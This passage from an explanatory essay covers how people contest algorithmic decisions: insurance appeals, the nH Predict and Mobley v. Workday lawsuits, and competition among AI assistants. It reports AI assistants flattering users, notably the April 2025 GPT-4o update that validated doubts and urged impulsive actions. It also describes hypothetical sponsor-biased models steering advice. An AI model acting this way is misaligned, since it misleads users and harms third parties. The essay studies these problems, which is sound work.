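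Centene reversed more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and 54 per cent on HealthCare.gov, which fits this explanation. UnitedHealth's figures fit less well. It reversed 81 per cent in Medicaid, where the other insurers reversed between 22 and 48 per cent, so company policy must matter too.

#### Why a lost appeal may not change the rule

An insurer that reverses hundreds of refusals can keep the criteria that produced them, and may find this profitable. Suppose appeals reverse a share v of its wrongful refusals. It saves S on each one that stands, and each reversal costs it P on top of the treatment it should have paid for anyway. Wrongful refusals remain profitable while

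(1 − v)S > vP.

If a wrongful refusal saves the insurer 2,000 dollars and appeals reverse 62 per cent of such refusals, as in the table's first column, P has to exceed about 1,200 dollars before the insurer has a reason to fix the rule. If appeals reverse 13 per cent, P has to exceed about 13,000 dollars. An insurer that loses an appeal usually just pays for the treatment, so P may be little more than the cost of handling the paperwork. A fine for each reversal would raise P, but it might also make insurers less willing to reverse their own decisions.

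### What keeps people quiet

Appeals take time that sick people and busy doctors may not have. Lawsuits are far more expensive. Johnson and colleagues report that the lawyers for the Idaho plaintiffs spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the total would be more than $640,000. No rejected applicant would spend that over one warehouse job, but 15,000 people suing together could split the cost at about $43 each.

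People may also fear retaliation. An applicant who complains about a questionnaire may want to apply to the same company next year, and a patient who quarrels with his insurer will need its approval for later treatment. American law forbids employers from punishing applicants for complaining about discrimination, but an applicant would struggle to prove that her next application failed because of her complaint. It is hard to measure how often fear stops people from complaining, because there is usually no record of a complaint that was never made.

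AI has made the paperwork easier. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes tools, some of them free, that draft an appeal letter from a patient's medical records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. In the game between the citizen and the government, this lowers c, the burden of objecting. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.1, people have a reason to object before leaving when their outside option is worth up to 0.9, rather than 0.7.

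Easy appeals would also make it harder for an insurer to refuse only the people it expects not to appeal. But the extra appeals would probably be weaker on average, so the overturn rate could fall even if insurers judged every request as before. Insurers can also use software to answer appeals, which may give patients a faster reply without a fresh judgement.

### Rights to a human decision

When a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, the European Union's data protection law generally gives that person the right not only to an explanation but also to have a human step in, to put their side and to contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, was making such decisions if lenders relied heavily on its scores. By that reasoning, a vendor can owe these rights directly to people it has never dealt with.

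California will apply a similar rule from 1 January 2027. Businesses that use software in place of human judgement for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, will have to let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can reverse the result. The rule has exceptions, including some for hiring. Opting out is an unusual kind of exit, because an applicant can avoid the algorithm and still apply to the employer.

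American rules on health insurance concentrate on who may refuse. Medicare Advantage insurers may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review such refusals. States began to pass their own laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2024, and more followed in 2025 and 2026. KFF describes those in force or enacted by 28 April 2026:

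- Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.
- Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's own history and circumstances.
- California requires insurers to check their tools periodically for accuracy.
- Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the systems at any time.
- Washington requires insurers to apply AI tools fairly and without discrimination.

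These laws do not cover most workers with employer insurance, because federal law generally exempts plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the claims. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, while leaving states their general powers to protect consumers. It is unclear whether the override would apply to the insurance laws.

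#### When the reviewer barely looks

Requiring a person to make each refusal helps only if that person examines the case. In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna had refused 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had already picked out claims that did not match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches.

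The federal Department of Labor made a similar accusation against a company that runs employers' health plans. KFF says the department alleged that the company had refused claims in bulk without judging whether each treatment was necessary. The case ended in a settlement that set up a fund for the patients, so no court ruled on the allegation.

Managers can also leave reviewers little practical freedom to disagree. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth, UnitedHealth's review subsidiary, had set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length forecast by its nH Predict program. An employee could therefore depart from the forecast for one patient, but not for many.

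Regulators could test whether reviewers are reading the files by comparing their decisions with the program's recommendations and measuring how long they took. If a reviewer agrees with the software 99 per cent of the time, the software may be excellent or the reviewer may not be reading the files. The time spent on each file helps to distinguish the two.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company had used the program to cut short care that doctors considered necessary, and that the program was wrong 90 per cent of the time, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. The example of the two imaginary insurers shows that an error rate for all refusals cannot be inferred from that figure.

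UnitedHealth used some of the tactics that Pi and colleagues describe. It said the algorithm only advises the people who decide, and it tried to limit how much it had to reveal about the algorithm. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with its members. He also excused the families from finishing Medicare's appeals process first. In May 2026, KFF described such lawsuits as still moving through the courts.

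### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a degree in finance, and he has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none had hired him. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2024) gives examples. He applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there on contract, and got a rejection the next month. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and got a rejection in less than an hour.

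Mobley had therefore tried exit more than 100 times, but he kept reaching employers that used the same vendor. Each employer knew only of its own decision, so it had little reason to suspect a pattern. To sue them one by one, he would have had to prove each time that a single rejection was discriminatory. In 2023 he instead sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

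#### Whether a vendor can be an employer

American law against discrimination in hiring applies to employers and employment agencies. Workday said it was neither, because it sells software and its customers decide whom to hire. Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of its customers.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted as plausible the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and an employer cannot escape them by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of that function to it, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. A vendor whose software only carried out an employer's criteria by rote would not be an agent, so a company that sells spreadsheets does not become one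 when a recruiter uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants.

Lin rejected the employment agency theory. She also dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate and a claim under California law that it had aided discrimination by others. She allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed, which alleges that a practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, regardless of intent. The ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable.

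The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission's guidance on AI in hiring was later deleted, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. Applicants now depend more on private lawsuits like Mobley's.

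#### Fifteen thousand applicants

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people join by signing up. The U.S. District Court, N.D. California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains why applicants for very different jobs could sue together. Whether Workday's AI puts people over forty at a disadvantage has the same answer for all of them, even if some employers rely on its recommendations more than others. The harm they alleged was having to compete on unequal terms, so they did not yet have to show that they would otherwise have been hired.

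Workday had argued that nobody belonged in the collective because the company makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and to the company's account of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Law and the Workplace reports that, by Workday's own count, employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin answered that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

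The plaintiffs then had to find these people. HR Dive reports that Lin ordered Workday to give an administrator a list of employers by 10 September 2025. People who had applied through Workday at age 40 or older since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to the notice reposted by KCCR. More than 15,000 did, a tiny share if Workday's estimate was even roughly right.

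A lawsuit forces a company to answer, but not to reveal everything. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2026) records that in January 2026, a week before a deadline, the plaintiffs asked for six more months because, they said, Workday had produced evidence late or incompletely. Law360 reports that a judge also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. That data may be the best evidence of whether the software treats older applicants worse. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the plaintiffs did win a ruling allowing them to bring claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there.

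#### Workday's filings of November 2026

The plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes, which would normally cover everyone who fits the definition without requiring them to sign up. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said two companies had built the three features at issue, and each of its more than 11,500 customers chooses which to switch on. It also said that, for most of the 15,000, there was no evidence its AI had ever scored them.

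That last argument is serious, but it partly reflects how little applicants can find out. The employer and Workday are the ones who know whether a feature was switched on. Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This doesn't show that the features made no difference. If a feature halved an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10 to 5 per cent, she would still get rejection or silence nearly every time from both sets of employers. Only a comparison of rates across many applicants could reveal the gap. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

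Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each member will have to continue alone, and few could afford to. Four years of litigation have forced Workday to explain some of its software and have established that a vendor can, in principle, be liable. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and the rejections have not been reversed.

### What makes organisations drop an algorithm

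Campaigners sometimes get an algorithm dropped without a court's help. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics had called on organisations to abandon, and 24 of them had been dropped by at least one organisation. They chose well-documented cases, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

In most of the 24 cases the organisation itself decided to stop using the algorithm, often after bad publicity. For four years, Oregon's human services department had been trying out a program that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. The Associated Press published a story about the program that prompted questions from a US senator, and the department dropped it two weeks after the story appeared. When a court ended an algorithm's use, the process always took much longer, often several years.

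Complaints that organisations resolved in private were less likely than others to end an algorithm's use. Insurance appeals have this weakness because they happen one at a time and out of public view. Each patient who wins has less reason to go to a journalist, and none of them learns how many others received the same refusal.

Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than algorithms that organisations use on other people. Chatbot users know that the chatbot exists, can post its worst answers online and can stop using it, whereas people scored by a police force or benefits office may not know about the program for years. The finding is consistent with this difference between users and decision subjects, but chatbots are also easier to remove because fewer other systems depend on them.

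#### After one client leaves

Dropping an algorithm rarely undoes its past decisions. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had reconsidered the CVs rejected by a hiring tool that its owner later abandoned. The formula that set British students' A-level grades in 2020 was an exception. After protests, the exam boards withdrew its grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

A city that stops using an AI program protects its own residents, but the vendor may carry on as before. When cities such as Palo Alto dropped PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, the company still had contracts with dozens of others, many of them undisclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the program, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology, and versions of the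 program survive.

Courts have tended not to hold vendors responsible, too. Arkansas paid $460,000 to settle with three people whose care it had cut, while interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, paid nothing. Hundreds of others affected by the cuts got no compensation. If the agent theory in Mobley's case succeeds, a hiring vendor could have to pay for harm done through all its customers at once, which would give it a reason to fix the model that no single customer could give it by leaving.

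### Complaints backed by someone who can leave

In the game between the citizen and the government, objections had force because the citizen could threaten to leave. In many of these disputes, the person objecting has nowhere to go, and the result depends on whether the organisation can do without the algorithm. British students could not take their exams under another government, but teachers' assessments were ready to replace the formula, and the government backed down within the same year. Arkansas had no replacement ready, so when it lost its algorithm, officials had to rush to set up a new way of allocating care.

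Protests by Google's staff helped to end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program, but failed to end Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. According to Pi and colleagues, the Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. That clause may not have been decisive, because Google also had a commercial interest in keeping the contract, but it meant management could not have granted the protesters' main demand even if it had wanted to.

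Employers that use Workday are in a better position, because they can switch off a feature without replacing the whole system. An applicant's complaint might persuade one employer to do that. But Workday would lose little revenue as long as that employer kept its subscription, so it would keep selling the feature to others.

The man who needs a spinal operation has no such option, and his insurer may not mind if he leaves. His appeal can still have some effect if he is in Medicare Advantage, because the independent reviewer can order the insurer to pay.

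## Competition among AI assistants and alignment to their users

The warehouse applicant brings the employer no revenue, and the patient may cost his insurer more than he will ever pay in premiums. Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice has far more power to leave, because she is both the user and the person the advice affects, the company wants her business, and she can ask a rival the same question within a minute. Exit should therefore correct AI assistants if it corrects any AI systems.

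The company that provides an AI assistant may have different goals from its users. It may want them to buy from a sponsor, share its politics or keep typing. An assistant is aligned to its users to the extent that it acts for their goals and interests instead of its provider's. According to the market argument, competition will produce this alignment even if no company aims for it, because users will drop an assistant that serves them badly.

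### Rival biases that cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this prediction in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their model, a user chooses an action, and the best choice depends on facts that the AI models have more information about than she does. Each provider has its own interest in which action she chooses.

In the version closest to choosing a subscription, the providers first fix how their models will answer any question, as companies do when they train and release a model. The user then tries every model, keeps the one that gives her the best results on average, and talks to it before acting. The providers she rejected also gain or lose from her action.

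The result depends on a condition about the providers' goals. Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for how good it is for provider i. There must be some weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c, for which

w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

is within ε of u(a, y) for every action and every state of the facts. In other words, a weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goals, even if no single provider shares them. Nobody has to know the weights.

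Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses AI models sponsored by rival drug makers. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one nothing. Each company gets whatever the doctor gets, plus 14 whenever she prescribes its drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Average of the companies |
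|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Drug A | 10 | 24 | 10 | 17 |
| Drug A | Drug B | 0 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Drug B | Drug A | 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Drug B | Drug B | 10 | 10 | 24 | 17 |

Both companies would rather sell their own drug than have the patient get the right one. But the average of their payoffs is always 7 more than the doctor's payoff, so the condition holds with ε equal to zero.

Suppose 60 per cent of patients need drug A, and the doctor cannot tell which ones without a model's help. If she relies on a model from company A that always recommends drug A, the average payoffs are 6 for her, 20 for company A and 6 for company B. If company B released a model that always recommends the right drug, the doctor would switch to it, raising her payoff to 10 and company B's to 15.6. If company B were only slightly more honest than company A, company A could win the doctor back by being more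 honest still. This competition ends only when the doctor has a model that always recommends the right drug.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the user is getting less than a perfectly aligned model would give her, moving her to the aligned model's outcome would raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, so at least one provider would gain. That provider can cause the move alone, because the user will choose its model once it is the best. So when no provider has a reason to change its model (a Nash equilibrium), the user is at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned one.

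The result fails if the providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose company A sponsors both models. It gets 20 if they always recommend drug A, but would get only 18.4 if either became honest. Neither model therefore improves, and the doctor still gets 6 however often she switches between them.

### How close real models come

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models comes closer to a person's judgements than any single model. In one test, they told a language model to answer as an ordinary person with common sense, and treated its ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios as the user's views. They then collected ratings under 100 reworded versions of that instruction, to imitate 100 attempts to capture what the user wants. The best weighted mix had about half the squared error of the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was the average score from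 real viewers, the mix cut the error by more than 70 per cent. A plain average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single version.

Another test used Americans' answers to opinion polls on subjects such as race, gender and climate, with nine language models representing the providers. The best mix of models matched individual respondents better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models.

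These results make the condition more believable but don't prove it. A mix of models can match the user's goals better than any one model and still not match them closely. The theorem also needs a small gap for every action and situation, while the tests measured average error. The ethics test used one model under different instructions, so it is weak evidence about real companies. Errors should average out if companies all aim at the user's goals and miss at random, but the research on hiring found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

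The researchers also simulated the selection game with up to six providers and a few possible actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second provider usually helped her a great deal. But the simulated providers kept improving their offers until none could gain by changing its own, and the user always knew which offer was best. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the user uses the models optimally and draws the right conclusions from what she learns.

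### One model for everybody

Real assistants serve many people who want different things. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), compares providers that can tailor a model to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one, as happens when anyone can download a model.

Tailoring preserves the guarantee for every user if each provider's goal splits into separate parts for each user, and each user's goals are close to a mix of the parts that concern her. This works because a provider can win over one badly served user without changing what anyone else sees.

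With a single public model, the guarantee can fail completely. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two users each choose among 20 options, only one of which is right, or do nothing. The right pick is worth 1 to a user, doing nothing 0.1 and a wrong pick 0. Two providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if the first user picks correctly and 0.75 if the second does nothing, and provider 2 wants the reverse.

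If both providers keep quiet, the users do nothing, because doing nothing gives each of them 0.1 and a guess is worth only 0.05 on average. Each provider then gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the answer would reveal it to both users and get only 0.25, so both keep quiet, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1.

This changes when providers can tailor what they tell each user. Provider 1 can tell only the first user, and provider 2 can tell only the second. Each has a reason to do so whatever the other does, so both users get a payoff of 1. The providers get 0.25 each, less than if both had kept quiet. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result in economics, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete away their own profits.

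A single public model can be enough if the providers' goals are a positive mix of the users' goals and the model can reveal everything its provider knows. But one new user can undo that guarantee for everyone else, which does not happen with tailored models. In polling data, with demographic groups standing in for users, the stricter condition for a single public model fitted about 30 to 40 per cent less well than the condition for tailored models. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest to match.

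In Schwartz and Wilde's argument about informed minorities, by contrast, tailoring can hurt careless shoppers, because careful shoppers protect them only if the firm must offer everyone the same deal. That protection isn't needed in Collina and colleagues' model, where every user recognizes the assistant that serves her best. If real users can't do this, a provider can use tailoring to give honest answers to users who check and more profitable answers to everyone else.

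### What users reward

Users may fail to recognize good advice because they prefer advice that agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 online forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51 per cent of the time.

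In one experiment reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or one more willing to disagree. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologize or make amends. They nevertheless rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not track whether participants came back.

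Participants called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as they did the non-flattering one. Advice about a quarrel is thus a credence good, like a car repair, because people have trouble judging its quality even after they use it. For example, someone who never apologizes doesn't find out how the friendship would have gone if she had.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a setup closer to the selection game. They had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

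In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those assigned a neutral one. The difference was small, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, and the group with the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people. That group also felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. A longer trial may therefore not help users choose better, because the chatbot becomes more appealing while its drawbacks appear in other parts of their lives.

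#### Evidence against a race to flatter

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give reasons to worry less. They asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI model about some of the decisions, and then chose. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the chats brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. More than 80 per cent of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the chats to push people further apart.

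The likely explanation is that the chats contained useful information and that people used to flattering assistants partly discounted the flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first leaning more than others. When the researchers instructed the model to flatter more, the chats brought people's views together less. Participants also found that version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the last result could plausibly be due to chance.

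The studies disagree less than they seem to. Cheng and Ibrahim found that people preferred flattering models to neutral or critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people mildly preferred an ordinary assistant, which already flatters, to one that flatters more. Users may want a moderate amount of agreement, and companies may already supply about that amount. The studies also involved different kinds of decisions. A model can supply facts about an investment problem, but most of what it knows about a quarrel comes from the person describing it.

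Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The size of this imbalance varied between models but had not risen since 2024, which is reassuring because it suggests that companies are not competing to flatter users more. However, the shared imbalance makes the second condition for exit, that the alternatives decide differently, harder to meet. A user who wants an assistant that weighs both sides equally can find one that flatters less, but none of the tested models would fully satisfy her.

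In the theory of Collina and colleagues, a bias that all providers share does not cancel out. If every provider profits when users feel pleased enough to return, their goals are all biased in the same direction, as with two models that have the same sponsor. The user may even create this bias herself by repeatedly choosing the assistant that agrees with her.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

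Users' feedback had helped cause the problem. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on these ratings to the model's training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, reports that this weakened the other rewards used in training. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it, partly because it had done well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare how they respond.

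Every measure of what users liked in the moment had therefore favored the faulty update. Similarly, in Hashimoto and colleagues' model of user retention, average error falls while the service fails one group. Voice, rather than exit, led OpenAI to correct the update. Users complained in public and described the fault, which could not have been identified from a drop in subscriptions alone. OpenAI could also act quickly because it still had the previous version.

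OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users adjust how ChatGPT behaves. The first change should catch advice that people come to regret, but not flattery that they continue to enjoy. Letting users choose a style has the same limit, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people picked the flattering one.

Public complaint can also push a company towards the more agreeable product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people who had grown attached to the older model's warmth protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

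Other users stop trusting an assistant once they notice that it flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who concluded that ChatGPT's feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position, and some who lost confidence in work it had praised. Others in the study valued the validation and said it had helped their mental health. A company cannot tell from these reactions alone which group is better off.

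### How often people leave, and over what

An October 2026 study by Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao examined American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and found that customers often switched providers or cancelled, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, reports that between 20 and 45 per cent of customers were still with their original provider after a year.

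The firms Hirschman described would be alarmed to lose more than half of their customers in a year, and such losses give a company reason to pay attention to its customers. But only 2.9 per cent of consumers in the data paid for any of these services in April 2026, so the figures cover a small group. Some of those who stopped paying may have gone back to a free version of the same assistant. If people leave when a rival releases a stronger model, their departures push companies to build stronger models, and a company could do that without making its assistant more honest.

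Some users give a reason for leaving. In 2026 a youth-led campaign called QuitGPT urged people to delete ChatGPT and boycott OpenAI. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, reports that the campaigners were concerned about the company's power, influence and ambitions. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a group backing President Trump and another $25 million to one that wants less regulation of AI. By June, the campaign said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel.

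The figure of 700,000 pledges is the campaign's own count, and people who pledged may not have cancelled. If all of them had been paying 20 dollars a month and left, OpenAI would have lost 168 million dollars a year. If they had all been using the free version, it would have lost little immediate revenue and about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. Organising solved one of the problems with exit, because OpenAI could read why people were leaving. But the campaigners objected to the company's politics, and a change in its political donations would not change the advice ChatGPT gives.

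### When the assistant knows its user

Leaving may become harder as assistants store more about their users. An assistant that has a person's past conversations can use details about her job, her health problems and how she likes things explained. If she switches to another assistant, she has to provide those details again or accept worse answers for a while.

The doctor's example shows how this could weaken competition. Suppose she has used company A's model for a year, and would lose the equivalent of 2 points per patient by starting again with another. Company A could then recommend the wrong drug to half of the patients who need drug B. The doctor's average would fall from 10 to 8, and company A's would rise from 18.4 to 19.2. A perfectly honest model from company B would also leave her with 8, after subtracting the 2 points for switching, so she has no reason to move. More generally,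 with a switching burden of s, the proof by Collina and colleagues guarantees only that the user does at most s or 2ε worse, whichever is larger, than she would with a perfectly aligned model.

The sequel's guarantee for tailored models has a related gap. It compares the user's outcome with what a perfectly aligned provider could achieve using only the information that the competing providers have in common, so it doesn't cover what one assistant has learned about her over the years. That assistant's provider could use the knowledge to help her or to steer her, and competition would not force it to help, because no rival could offer the same thing.

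She may be able to take some of the history with her. European law gives people a right to move personal data they supplied from one company to another, but regulators do not read it as covering what the company inferred from those data. The high turnover among paying customers suggests that the prospect of losing their history did not yet stop many of them from leaving. It may stop those who confide in an assistant most, and they are also the people flattery is most likely to affect.

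### When the user is not the person affected

Under the theory, competition protects whoever uses the model. In the doctor's example it also protects patients, but only because the doctor's payoff rises and falls with their health. If the user is an insurer that saves money by refusing treatment, competition among vendors works just as well for the insurer but badly for the patient. Suppose two vendors' programs are equally good at catching useless treatment, but one wrongly refuses 20 patients a year and the other 100. If each wrongful refusal saves the insurer 2,000 dollars and few patients leave, the harsher program is worth 160,000 dollars a year more to the insurer, and a vendor that reduced its wrongful refusals could lose the contract.

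Hiring is similar, though employers have less reason to want mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, and a screening model finds ten good workers but passes over 200 others who would have done as well. A rival model that gave those 200 a fair chance would also find ten good workers, so the employer has no reason to pay for the change. A model can therefore be well aligned to its user but bad for many of the people it judges, even when vendors compete harder for employers' business.

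Flattery also harms people who are not users. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. If the user then never apologizes to a friend, the friend has no subscription to cancel and probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved.

People can sometimes use one AI system to contest another's decision, as patients do when they ask a chatbot to draft an appeal to their insurer. Competition among assistants should improve those drafts, but it does not make the insurer's program any fairer to the patient.

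#### What companies' rules say about everyone else

The company that makes a model can protect outsiders by limiting what the model will do for any user. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such rules.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should still care about other people's interests. If it negotiates for someone, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. The constitution also counts refusing to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf as part of good professional conduct.

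How much this helps the warehouse applicant depends on how the employer uses the model. If she answers questions from a chatbot built on Claude, she would probably be a user in Anthropic's sense, which covers people who talk to the model, and operators may not use Claude to discriminate illegally against users. If the employer gives her CV to Claude to score, she is not a principal, and she has to rely on Claude's broader instructions to avoid harm and to care about people its actions affect.

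OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, deals with her case more directly. It tells models to be fair when they make decisions about individuals, such as hiring recommendations, by ignoring protected traits and irrelevant details and applying the same standards to similar cases. A model that followed this rule would not mark applicants down for being over 45, but it could still apply an employer's bad criterion consistently to everyone.

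Neither company gives the applicant a say. Both instruct their models to treat text in a document as information rather than instructions. This stops applicants from hiding commands in their CVs, but it also means the model has no duty to pass on a request like "please have a person check this" at the bottom of her CV.

Publishing rules also does not guarantee that models will follow them. The Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered them. Users noticed within days because the answers were addressed to them. A rejected job applicant never sees what the model wrote about her, so she cannot report that it broke a rule. The employer does see it, but if the rules are inconvenient, it can switch to a provider with looser ones or download a model and run it without them. The employer, not the applicant, can threaten to leave,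 which gives providers a reason to relax the rules that protect her.
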